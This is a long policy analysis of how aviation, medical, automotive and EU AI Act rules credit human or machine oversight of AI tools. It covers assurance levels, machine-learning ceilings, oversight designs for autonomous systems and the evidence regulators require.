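Aircraft makers use development assurance levels (DAL), of which A is the most demanding. For air traffic software, providers use software assurance levels (SWAL), which run from 1 (the most demanding) to 4. In Issue 02, EASA describes the AI level as "rather independent" of how critical an application is, and notes that a Level 1A application could be safety-critical.

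Software that places aircraft symbols on a controller's screen only provides information, but if it shows an aircraft in the wrong place, the controller may have no other source to check it against. A program that sorts old incident reports without supervision is highly autonomous but could do little immediate harm.

The assurance level and the AI level both affect how much work an applicant has to do. Issue 02 lists many objectives, such as documenting the training data or measuring the trained model's performance. At high assurance levels, the applicant must meet some of them "with independence", which means someone other than the developer does the checking. At low levels, some objectives become optional. More objectives apply as the AI level rises and the system takes on more of the task. Some start at 1B or 2A, and others apply only at 2B. The added objectives mostly concern human factors,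 including how the system explains itself and how it works with its user.

Some objectives directly address the human's role in checking the system. One requires the applicant to assess whether users will lose skills, and to counter that risk with training. Another requires a system that "bears no risk of creating over-reliance". Few useful tools could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because people have reason to check a tool less when it is usually right. An applicant can more realistically measure how much over-reliance occurs and design the system to limit it.

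### Where the human check gets its credit

Aircraft and air traffic rules define a "system" differently. A standard for aircraft equipment defines it as a combination of inter-related items. Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which governs air traffic providers in the EU, defines the functional system as a combination of procedures, people and equipment. An air traffic control provider therefore assesses the controller and the tool together, and may take into account the controller's ability to catch errors.

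Organisations that supply other services, such as surveillance data, carry out a narrower "safety support assessment". They must show that their system will behave as specified, and only as specified, in a stated context. They don't have to estimate the risk to aircraft, so the assessment doesn't count a controller's response as reducing that risk.

European providers can assign a software assurance level (SWAL) using ED-153, guidelines from the standards body EUROCAE. The analyst assumes that the software has failed, grades the severity of the effects that could follow, and judges how likely the failure is to cause them. If the effect is an accident and the failure would very possibly cause it, the software needs SWAL 1. The required level becomes less strict as the likelihood falls.

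That likelihood depends partly on whether a human catches the error. It plays the same role as the miss rate in the formula for the tolerable error rate, although ED-153 also counts luck and other safeguards, and uses broad categories instead of exact probabilities. For a tool that proposes turns, an analyst may assign SWAL 1 or 2 if they think controllers would seldom notice a bad one, or SWAL 3 or 4 if they think controllers would nearly always notice. The CARA method allowed miss rates of both 1% and 30% for this task, so analysts could defend quite different levels for the same software.

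An analyst could also count the controller twice. European guidance on grading hazards proposes three sets of severity indicators: effects on the air navigation service, exposure and recovery. Some of these already take likelihood into account. If an analyst gives a failure a lower severity because the controller could recover from it, and then a lower likelihood because the controller would probably notice it, the same human check lowers the assurance level twice. To avoid this, the analyst could grade severity as if nobody intervened and count the controller only in the likelihood.

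EASA expects applicants to define and validate their assumptions. Before the system enters service, they should set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for monitoring whether those assumptions hold. A provider that assigned SWAL 4 because controllers would catch 99% of errors would therefore need evidence for that figure. But EASA doesn't specifically mention measuring the catch rate, so a provider could monitor the tool's errors closely and learn little about how often controllers missed them.

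### The limits on machine learning

EASA also limited the assurance levels at which it would initially accept machine learning, with slightly different limits for aircraft and air traffic. The first column of this table uses a third scale, AL, to which Issue 02 matches the aircraft and air traffic scales. The limits shown are for supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answer.

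| AL | Aircraft software | Air traffic software | Initially accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAL A | SWAL 1 | No |
| 2 | DAL B | No equivalent | No |
| 3 | DAL C | SWAL 2 | Only as DAL C |
| 4 | No equivalent | SWAL 3 | Yes |
| 5 | DAL D | SWAL 4 | Yes |

An aircraft maker can therefore propose machine learning at DAL C, while an air traffic provider can go no higher than SWAL 3, which is one step lower on the common scale. For unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, EASA accepts only the lowest level on that scale. The guidance also excludes models that keep learning in service.

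EASA says it set the limit because it has little operating experience with its guidance, and because nobody has yet settled on an acceptable way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It plans to revisit the limit as it gains experience.

Because of the ceiling, the likelihood judgement in ED-153 can determine whether a tool is eligible to use machine learning. If an assessor decides that controllers would probably miss the tool's bad proposals, and the tool comes out at SWAL 2, EASA won't initially accept machine learning for it. If the assessor decides that controllers would catch nearly all of them, the same tool may come out at SWAL 3 and become eligible. A provider that wants to use the tool therefore has a strong reason to prefer the second judgement.

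In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes assign a component a lower assurance level than its function would call for, because an independent component protects against its failure. Issue 02 also prohibits such reductions inside an AI/ML constituent, which is EASA's term for a bounded set of hardware or software that contains at least one trained model, together with the conventional processing around it. Separate constituents in one system can still have different levels.

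The restriction covers items within the constituent. It doesn't appear to stop a provider from taking credit for the controller's checks earlier, when it sets a level for the whole constituent. A human check may therefore still bring the whole tool below the ceiling, even though a second program inside the tool couldn't lower the level of the model it checks.

### Estimating how often a trained model fails

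Conventional software assurance relies on disciplined development and does not quantify software reliability. Where a machine-learning safety case needs numbers, EASA expects the developer to use the model's measured performance to estimate conservatively how often each kind of model failure will occur.

One method in Issue 02 begins with the error on the data used for training. A model usually does worse on new data, and the difference is the generalisation gap:

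*expected error in service = error on the training data + generalisation gap*

In an invented example, a tool that proposes turns to controllers errs once in 10,000 training cases, and its developers can show that its error rate on new cases is higher by at most 4 in 10,000. It could then err in up to 5 of every 10,000 proposals, which is about once in 100 hours at 20 proposals an hour. If every uncaught error caused harm, controllers could miss no more than 1 error in 100,000 to meet a target of one harmful event in 10 million hours. No figure in CARA is close to that low. The tool would need a far lower error rate, other safeguards, or a use in which most errors do no harm.

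EASA warns that these errors are averages. In the earlier invented example, about half of a tool's errors fell in the hardest 1% of situations, where the controller also performed worst. An average over all traffic could look good without showing that concentration. EASA also acknowledges that relating machine learning probabilities to those in a safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

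The estimate holds only under the conditions the developers designed the model for, which EASA calls its operational design domain. For a conflict tool, the domain might specify the aircraft types, the airspace and the quality of the surveillance data. The system should detect when its inputs fall outside the domain, which can be simple for a few numerical inputs but is much harder for images or speech. Something else must then keep the operation safe. If the fallback is to return the task to the controller, the controller has to take over just when conditions are unusual.

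EASA's stated limit is that an AI technology should expose people to no more risk than an equivalent traditional system would, with no exception for advisory tools. A human check can help a tool meet this limit, but it doesn't increase the risk allowed.

### From guidance to proposed rules

EASA is now turning the concept papers into formal requirements. Its terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the basis. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a consultation draft of detailed specifications. The draft responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety.

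The NPA covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal to fit the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation, and air traffic providers will need it to know exactly what applies to them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA's responses were still pending in September.

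EASA brought Level 3 into its guidance on 3 June 2026, when it published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. EASA (2026) described the draft as the last concept paper planned under its roadmap and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. In some of the Level 3 operations it explores, the user would be in a remote location or absent.

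EASA has proposed rules for assistance (Level 1) and teamwork (Level 2), but has only draft guidance for autonomy (Level 3). Accountability may be one reason. In 2024 EASA considered that Levels 1 and 2 did not change existing accountability, because the user remained accountable, but said that Level 3 would need special consideration.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as cautioning against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority. The association accepts AI that supports analysis and improves efficiency, provided people remain the only decision-makers. Its position would exclude Level 3 and, on a strict reading, the automatic decisions at Level 2. Keeping a person as the formal decision-maker would preserve a clear chain of responsibility, but it wouldn't ensure that the person could detect a bad recommendation.

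### Oversight without a person watching

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby.vercel.app, 2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human supervisor.

A remote supervisor can correct only the failures that trigger an alert. If the system detects 90% of its dangerous failures, and the supervisor deals successfully with 90% of the resulting alerts, 81% of the failures are corrected. Better training for the supervisor can't raise the total above 90%. Failures are most likely to go uncorrected when the system is wrong but detects nothing unusual.

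Delegated oversight replaces the human check with a machine check, which testers can measure much faster in simulation. But the main system and its overseer may fail on the same difficult cases, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, so an assessor would still need evidence of how often the overseer fails *when the main system has failed*.

The blog post also reports that EASA proposes credit for a "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, it could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a set minimum level, and a dedicated EASA board would decide each case. This would soften EASA's 2024 position, which ruled out reductions within AI constituents.

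The argument for such credit is clearest for an alert that catches most of the conflicts controllers overlook. A demanding assurance process could delay the alert for years or make it too expensive to install, and an assessment limited to the alert's failures leaves out the conflicts it would have caught.

The benefit is harder to demonstrate for a tool that changes how controllers work, because they may scan the traffic less carefully or accept more aircraft. According to the blog post, the draft also allows "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world data before anyone relies on it. These can show how often a tool's proposals would have been wrong, but not how many of the wrong ones controllers would have accepted or whether their skills would have declined, because the controllers never used the tool.

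Net safety benefit is also a different reason for reducing the assurance level than a human check, which makes an error less likely to cause harm. A system can have a net safety benefit even if every error causes harm, as long as it prevents more harm than it adds. If a provider claimed both for the same tool, assessors would again have to watch for double counting, because the controller's corrections may be part of why operations with the tool are safer.

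### When checking can replace qualification

Qualification means demonstrating that a tool is dependable enough for its purpose. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA wrote that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

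For example, a provider might use AI to prepare the map data that its conflict software needs. If a separate process has time to compare every entry with the official source before the data enters service, an AI mistake should never reach a controller.

A controller assessing a proposed turn lacks most of these advantages. The controller may have only seconds to decide, the traffic display may use the same data as the tool, and nobody can verify the whole future path of every nearby aircraft in that time. EASA's paper also distinguishes the tools its statement covers, such as those that find patterns in large data sets, from AI systems that support operations. The statement is not a general exemption for AI that advises controllers.

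EASA wrote in the same paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs a clear and workable role, with training, alerts, a means of overriding the system and a way to recover. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" It also recognises that users may trust a system too much or too little.

Both statements fit the idea that a system should need more evidence the more people rely on it. A tool whose advice controllers almost always accept would then deserve more scrutiny than one whose advice they treat as a rough suggestion, even if both are formally at Level 1B.

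### Approval of equipment that separates aircraft

A separate EU classification of ground equipment does not depend on whether the equipment advises or acts. Under Regulation (EU) 2023/1768, equipment needs an EASA certificate if it supports air traffic control in separating aircraft, preventing collisions or communicating with pilots. For much navigation and surveillance equipment, an approved design organisation can instead declare that the design complies. Most remaining equipment needs only a statement of compliance, which the provider may be able to issue.

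A tool that proposes turns to keep aircraft apart therefore seems to need an EASA certificate, as would a system that transmitted the turns itself. The purpose of a conflict alert also fits the wording about preventing collisions. Advisory equipment may need less evidence for its certificate if it is given a lower assurance level, but separation equipment doesn't qualify for an easier route just because it is advisory. The provider must still do its own safety assessment before using certified equipment.

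Certifying a conflict alert also doesn't settle whether a provider can count on the alert when assessing the risk of another tool. EUROCONTROL requires providers to ignore the alert when setting capacity, which is a reason to ignore it in these risk assessments too. If a planning tool were acceptably safe only because the alert would catch its mistakes, the alert would become part of the normal means of separating aircraft instead of an extra layer. The operation would then fall below its safety target whenever the alert was switched off or suppressed.

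Leaving the alert out overstates the risk somewhat, because the alert will catch some of the conflicts that a planning tool creates. A provider that wanted to claim this benefit would have to show that the alert still works when the tool has failed, and that controllers respond to it in time. The claim would be weaker if the alert and the tool used the same surveillance data. The assurance level of the alert's software would also have to reflect its new role, so some of the savings on the planning tool would be spent on the alert.

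### The American approach and the joint standard

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes between "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, and "learning" AI, which continues to change. It doesn't use a comparable scale of AI levels. It proposes beginning with lower-risk uses, working within existing safety requirements and expanding as experience accumulates.

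The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person. It wants developers to treat AI as a tool, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. EASA's Level 2, by contrast, includes "human-AI teaming" and the virtual co-pilot. Controllers may question a tool more readily than something presented as a colleague, but an assessor can't tell from either description how many errors users catch.

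Like ED-153, the FAA's safety management rules for air traffic combine the severity of an outcome with its likelihood, and analysts can take existing safeguards into account. If the FAA's air traffic organisation initially rates a hazard as high risk, the separate FAA office that oversees it must approve the safeguards used to reduce that risk. If an AI tool's main safeguard were an attentive controller, the oversight office could ask at that point for evidence that the controller would catch the tool's errors.

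Warwick, in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation*, attributes the difficulty of harmonising European and American rules to the two sides' very different rulemaking processes. A shared technical standard could narrow the gap. SAE, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE are writing one for AI in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Workshop slides from June 2026 by ELISA (2026), a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical software, gave the end of 2026 as the planned publication date. In Issue 02, EASA said it expected to draw on SAE and EUROCAE's work when completing its own accepted methods of compliance, and the FAA's roadmap also favours industry standards.

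A joint standard can make evidence about how a trained model was developed easier to compare. Providers would still have to establish for themselves how often controllers catch the model's errors, because that depends on local traffic, procedures and staff.

HUCAN, a research project under SESAR, the EU's air traffic modernisation programme, has looked for a certification approach that covers both assistance and autonomy. Its first phase reviewed current certification methods for highly automated air traffic systems and found reason to go beyond them. The researchers proposed a single framework for technical reliability and human factors, and explored using automation levels to guide development and certification in more detail. For a system such as ARGOS, this could mean separate evidence requirements for the hours when it proposes solutions and the hours when it acts alone. EASA's fixed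 AI level doesn't make that distinction.

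## The same distinction in medicine, on the road and in EU law

US medical law goes further than aviation rules by exempting some advisory software from regulation altogether, because a clinician can check the advice. The rules for road vehicles and the EU's AI Act also give credit for a human check, but they differ in how much credit they give and what evidence they require.

### When medical advice escapes device regulation

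In 2016 the US Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The maker of excluded software doesn't need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and doesn't have to show the agency how often the advice is wrong. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exclusion, explains the four conditions that software must meet:

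- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

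FDA recommends that developers satisfy the independent-review condition by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how it works and how well it performed in clinical studies. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure can qualify if it names the practice guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient matches them and points out missing data.

FDA contrasts this with software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developers trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the clinician can't tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which factors led to the recommendation. FDA would regulate this software as a device.

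These recommendations make it possible for clinicians to check the software's output, but they don't establish that clinicians will do so. FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests, but it doesn't set a share of errors that clinicians must catch. It also doesn't limit the error rate of excluded software, even if clinicians miss a third of the mistakes. Hospitals and courts may still hold the maker to some standard.

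Human review doesn't always exempt software from medical device requirements, however. Software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed report and diagnosis can avoid them, but software that analyses the scan itself can't, even if a radiologist reviews every result. One possible justification is that a clinician can check a recommendation against a guideline more easily than against millions of pixels.

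### Urgent decisions and the 2026 revision

FDA doesn't accept that a clinician can independently review advice in a critical, time-sensitive task. Several of its examples differ mainly in urgency:

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack and similar events | Predicts the risk over the next 24 hours |
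| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device. FDA explains that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. A nurse who is reassured because a sepsis alarm has not sounded makes the second mistake, and so does a controller who scans less carefully because a conflict alert is running.

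The conflict alert, which gives two minutes of warning, would fail two of FDA's conditions because it analyses sensor data and leaves little time for review. A ten-minute conflict probe would also fail because it too uses sensor data. Neither tool would necessarily need the most demanding form of approval, since FDA's requirements for devices vary with risk.

The current guidance dates from January 2026 and replaced a 2022 version. Under the old version, software that gave a single recommendation counted as a device, so developers had to offer a list of options even when only one made sense. FDA now won't enforce device requirements when only one option makes sense, provided the software meets the other conditions. The software can then recommend one specific antibiotic, for example. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*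 (2026) points out that FDA hasn't explained how a developer should decide that only one option is "clinically appropriate".

The change makes the human check more important. A clinician who chooses from a list has to compare the options at least briefly, but one who is given a single recommendation only has to approve it. FDA expects the clinician to review and finalise many of these outputs, but cites no evidence on how often clinicians reject a wrong one.

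FDA also changed its reason for excluding urgent uses. In 2022 it treated urgency as part of the condition about recommendations, which critics said had no basis in the law. It now treats it as part of the independent-review condition. Urgent uses are still excluded, but the new reasoning is easier to defend because it concerns whether the clinician has time to check the recommendation. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes a similar move for automation bias. As Covington notes, FDA still hasn't defined when a decision becomes "time-critical".

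### A grid for generative AI

In August 2026 FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no policy. A summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), describes a grid with two axes. One axis runs from general information to advice that directs action, then to action under a clinician's supervision, and finally to fully autonomous action. The other measures the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause.

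Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash would rank low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high, although both only provide information. An AI that prescribed antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep infection would rank below one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. The FDA would ask for more evidence for functions that rank higher. Telling users to talk to their doctor wouldn't lower the ranking of advice that in effect directs them to act.

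*FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that FDA is considering stricter treatment for tools that patients use directly, because patients may be less able to recognise errors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to treating patient tools as riskier by default in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants the risk ranking to reflect the whole path from output to clinical action, including whether a human reviews the output and how qualified that reviewer is.

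The Chamber is right that a tool whose output a doctor will discuss next month differs from one that tells a patient to change a dose tonight. But a reviewer's qualifications are weak evidence of how many errors he or she will catch. According to its paper, FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for monitoring afterwards, which could include independent clinicians reviewing samples of real outputs. These reviewers could provide better evidence if they also recorded what the treating clinicians did with each wrong output, because they could then estimate the share of errors caught in ordinary use.

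### IDx-DR, a diagnosis without a clinician's reading

IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. An operator in a primary-care office photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system in any field of medicine.

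Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested software for detecting diabetic retinopathy. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy, at ten primary-care sites according to Healio's *AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnostic tool achieves FDA trial endpoints* (2018). Site staff operated the system after standard training. Certified photographers then took more detailed images and scans of the same patients, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The researchers compared the software's results with those grades.

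The software detected 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without such disease (its specificity). Both figures exceeded the targets set before the trial, 85% and 82.5%. The reading centre found more than mild disease in 198 people, so the software missed about 25 of them. The system produced a usable result for 96.1% of patients.

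A miss rate of roughly one in eight would be unacceptable for a system that separates aircraft. It can be acceptable in retinopathy screening because the disease usually develops slowly, another screening follows a year later, and many of these patients would otherwise have no eye examination. The repeat screening is a limited safeguard, since the software may miss the same damage again. Still, a system without a human check doesn't necessarily need an extremely low error rate. The acceptable rate also depends on the harm from each error and the realistic alternative to using the system.

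If IDx-DR wrongly reports disease, the specialist who receives the referral can correct the mistake, but if it wrongly clears a patient, nobody checks the patient's eyes again for a year. In the trial, about 4% of the people it cleared had the disease.

The autonomous system had to pass a prospective trial in the setting where doctors would use it. The FDA requires no such trial for a drug-recommendation tool that meets the conditions for exclusion, although a bad recommendation, if a doctor accepts it, could do more immediate harm than a missed screening result.

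### Controllability in road vehicles

Car makers use the ISO 26262 standard to manage failures in electronic systems. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and how well the people involved could avoid harm by reacting in time (controllability). The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development.

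The table gives the result for a potentially fatal failure in a common driving situation. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the standard's 90% threshold for C2.

| Controllability | Drivers or other road users usually able to avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | ASIL B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% or more | ASIL C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% | ASIL D |

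This is close to the earlier formula, but ISO 26262 gives less credit for the driver. If drivers fail to avert harm in only 1% of cases, the formula allows a hundred times as many failures as with no driver. The standard's target for random hardware failures is one in 100 million hours at ASIL D and one in 10 million at ASIL B, a factor of ten. For software, it sets no target failure rate, but the development methods it calls for vary with the ASIL.

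The evidence for a rating can be thin. The engineering paper *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) identifies controllability as the critical factor in setting the level, and says it is unclear how engineers should build the evidence for the rating they choose. An annex to the standard suggests testing 20 drivers for a C2 rating. If all 20 succeed, the result supports a success rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence, slightly below the 90% that C2 requires. Supporting the 99% required for C1 would take about 300 drivers, and the annex notes that such a test may not be feasible. Engineers are therefore most likely to rely on judgement for C1, the rating that earns the most credit.

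*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the rating can depend on the driver's attention. The study, done for the US road safety regulator, examined a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. At Level 2 on the scale set by the engineering body SAE, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no driver under certain conditions, and at Level 5 it never needs one.

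The researchers rated Level 2 twice, once with an attentive driver and once with an inattentive driver, a case they considered foreseeable misuse. For four of the five hazards, including sudden loss of lane centering, the required level rose from ASIL B to ASIL D when the driver was inattentive. The fifth hazard, excessive steering that takes the car out of its lane, needed ASIL D even with an attentive driver.

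They based the second rating on experiments in which drivers braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later after a period of automated driving. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 25 to 45 metres in that time. Other studies suggested that drivers take around ten seconds to refocus on the road, during which a car at the same speed travels about 300 metres.

The rating also affects what the car must do when a part fails. If the driver is attentive, lane centering can switch off at once. Otherwise it has to keep steering until the driver is ready, or bring the car to a stop, so it needs backup components. A maker who assumes an attentive driver can therefore use less hardware and produce less development evidence.

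Credit for the driver also depends on what the driver can still control. Brewer and colleagues rate an unintended sideways movement ASIL B when the brakes cause it, because the driver can still steer, and the stricter ASIL D when the steering system causes it. The same reasoning applies to a controller who spots a bad instruction but has lost the radio needed to correct it.

### Driver assistance and automated driving under UN rules

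Many countries approve new vehicles under regulations from a UN forum known as WP.29. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The system must check whether the driver is engaged, for instance by detecting hands on the wheel and where the driver is looking. If the driver disengages, it gives increasingly strong warnings and eventually stops the car if the driver doesn't respond. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 allow such systems to start some manoeuvres, such as lane changes, themselves on motorways.

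The 2025 change gives the driver a harder task. A driver who starts a lane change has already decided that it is appropriate, but when the car starts one, the driver has to judge whether it is appropriate while it is happening. Gaze monitoring can confirm that the driver is looking at the road but not that the driver has noticed a motorcycle in the next lane.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, relies less on the driver. It covers automated lane keeping, during which the driver may stop watching the road but must take over on request. If the driver doesn't respond within about ten seconds, the car stops itself. The car must therefore be able to reach a safe state without the driver, who is needed only to continue the journey.

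On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes requirements for a safety case and for a safety management system, the organisation and procedures a manufacturer uses to control risk. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* confirms that the rules cover vehicles with no person ready to take over. GlobalAutoRegs lists late changes to the requirements for what a vehicle does when its driving system can't continue and for the data it records.

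According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft that went to WP.29 required an automated system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". That is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The manufacturer has to argue that the system itself meets this standard, whereas the rules for driver assistance allow gaps in the system's abilities that the driver is expected to fill.

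The new regulation won't enter into force for countries that object to it or choose not to apply it at first (United Nations, 2026).

### Waymo's record without a driver

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, rather than having them approved under the UN system. Federal regulators can act on defects after sale, and states decide whether driverless cars may operate. In California, Waymo needs permits from two state agencies to carry paying passengers in its driverless taxis.

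Waymo now has far more operating experience than a test programme could supply. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough to compare over that distance, but deaths are too rare. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average driving over the same distance would produce only about three.

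A different kind of failure occurred in November 2026, when several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026).

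An attentive person at the wheel would almost certainly have recognised police cars blocking a road. Waymo has remote staff who can advise a car that requests help, but a car that doesn't detect its mistake may not request it. A fleet-wide check after the event stopped the error from continuing. Such a check can correct every car at once, which no human driver can do, but it protects people only if early failures are mild or rare. Because the cars share software, several can make the same mistake on the same day.

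Air traffic control would benefit less from this way of learning. Mid-air collisions are so rare that regulators would have to judge an autonomous controller by losses of separation and other precursors. A single failure could also kill hundreds of people before anyone could suspend the system.

### The AI Act's exemption for assistive tasks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. One route into that category is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also serve at least one of these purposes, which the table illustrates with examples adapted from the Act's introductory text:

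| Purpose | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| Improving work that a person has already completed | Polishing the wording of a finished document |
| Detecting departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Flagging a teacher's unusual grades after marking |
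| Preparing for an assessment | Translating documents before an official reads them |

A system that profiles individuals, for example by predicting their behaviour from personal data, never qualifies for the exemption. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, documents the reasons and registers the system in an EU database.

In most of these tasks a person still makes the decision, but in some that person can't check the tool's work. An official who receives a translated asylum application can't spot a mistranslation without knowing the original language. Although the tool has only prepared the file, its error can determine the result. A better test would be whether the person who decides has independent access to what the tool processed.

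The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tools doesn't cover AI in products such as medical devices, which a separate rule makes high-risk when the product needs an outside body's assessment. For aircraft and cars, the Act mostly applies through sector rules, and lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write those rules. The developer of an AI tool for air traffic controllers therefore can't avoid EASA's requirements by calling the tool preparatory.

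As adopted, the Act applies its high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to uses on the list and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the date that applies to a provider depends on that amendment. The Commission also proposed that providers no longer have to register exempt systems, which would make it harder for outsiders to see how providers use the exemption.

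### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

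A high-risk system with an excellent overseer must still meet the Act's other requirements, including risk management, suitable data and an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 14 is more cautious than the US exclusion in this respect, because it requires the human check in addition to evidence about the machine, not in place of it. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch, and knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily make a person less prone to it.

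Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. The second person adds less protection if both look at the same blurred photograph, since both may make the same mistake.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some emphasize that officials may override the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

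Green draws on research in which people struggled to judge the quality of algorithmic advice, followed wrong advice and overrode good advice. He concludes that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies require. The policies then give governments and vendors a reason to adopt flawed systems, because a person appears to be in charge. They can also shift blame for a bad system onto the official who approved its output.

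In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial score that predicts reoffending, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. The company that produced the score kept its method secret, so judges couldn't see how it weighed different factors. The court required written warnings about the score's limits, but nobody had to show that judges with these warnings could recognise a wrong score.

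One reply is that people have functions besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, points out that a person may be there to explain a decision, treat someone with dignity or take responsibility. This is a good reason to keep a judge in a courtroom even if the judge corrects few scores. But it doesn't justify tolerating a higher error rate, since a person who takes responsibility for a collision hasn't prevented it. Crootof and her co-authors want lawmakers to state which function they expect the person to perform.

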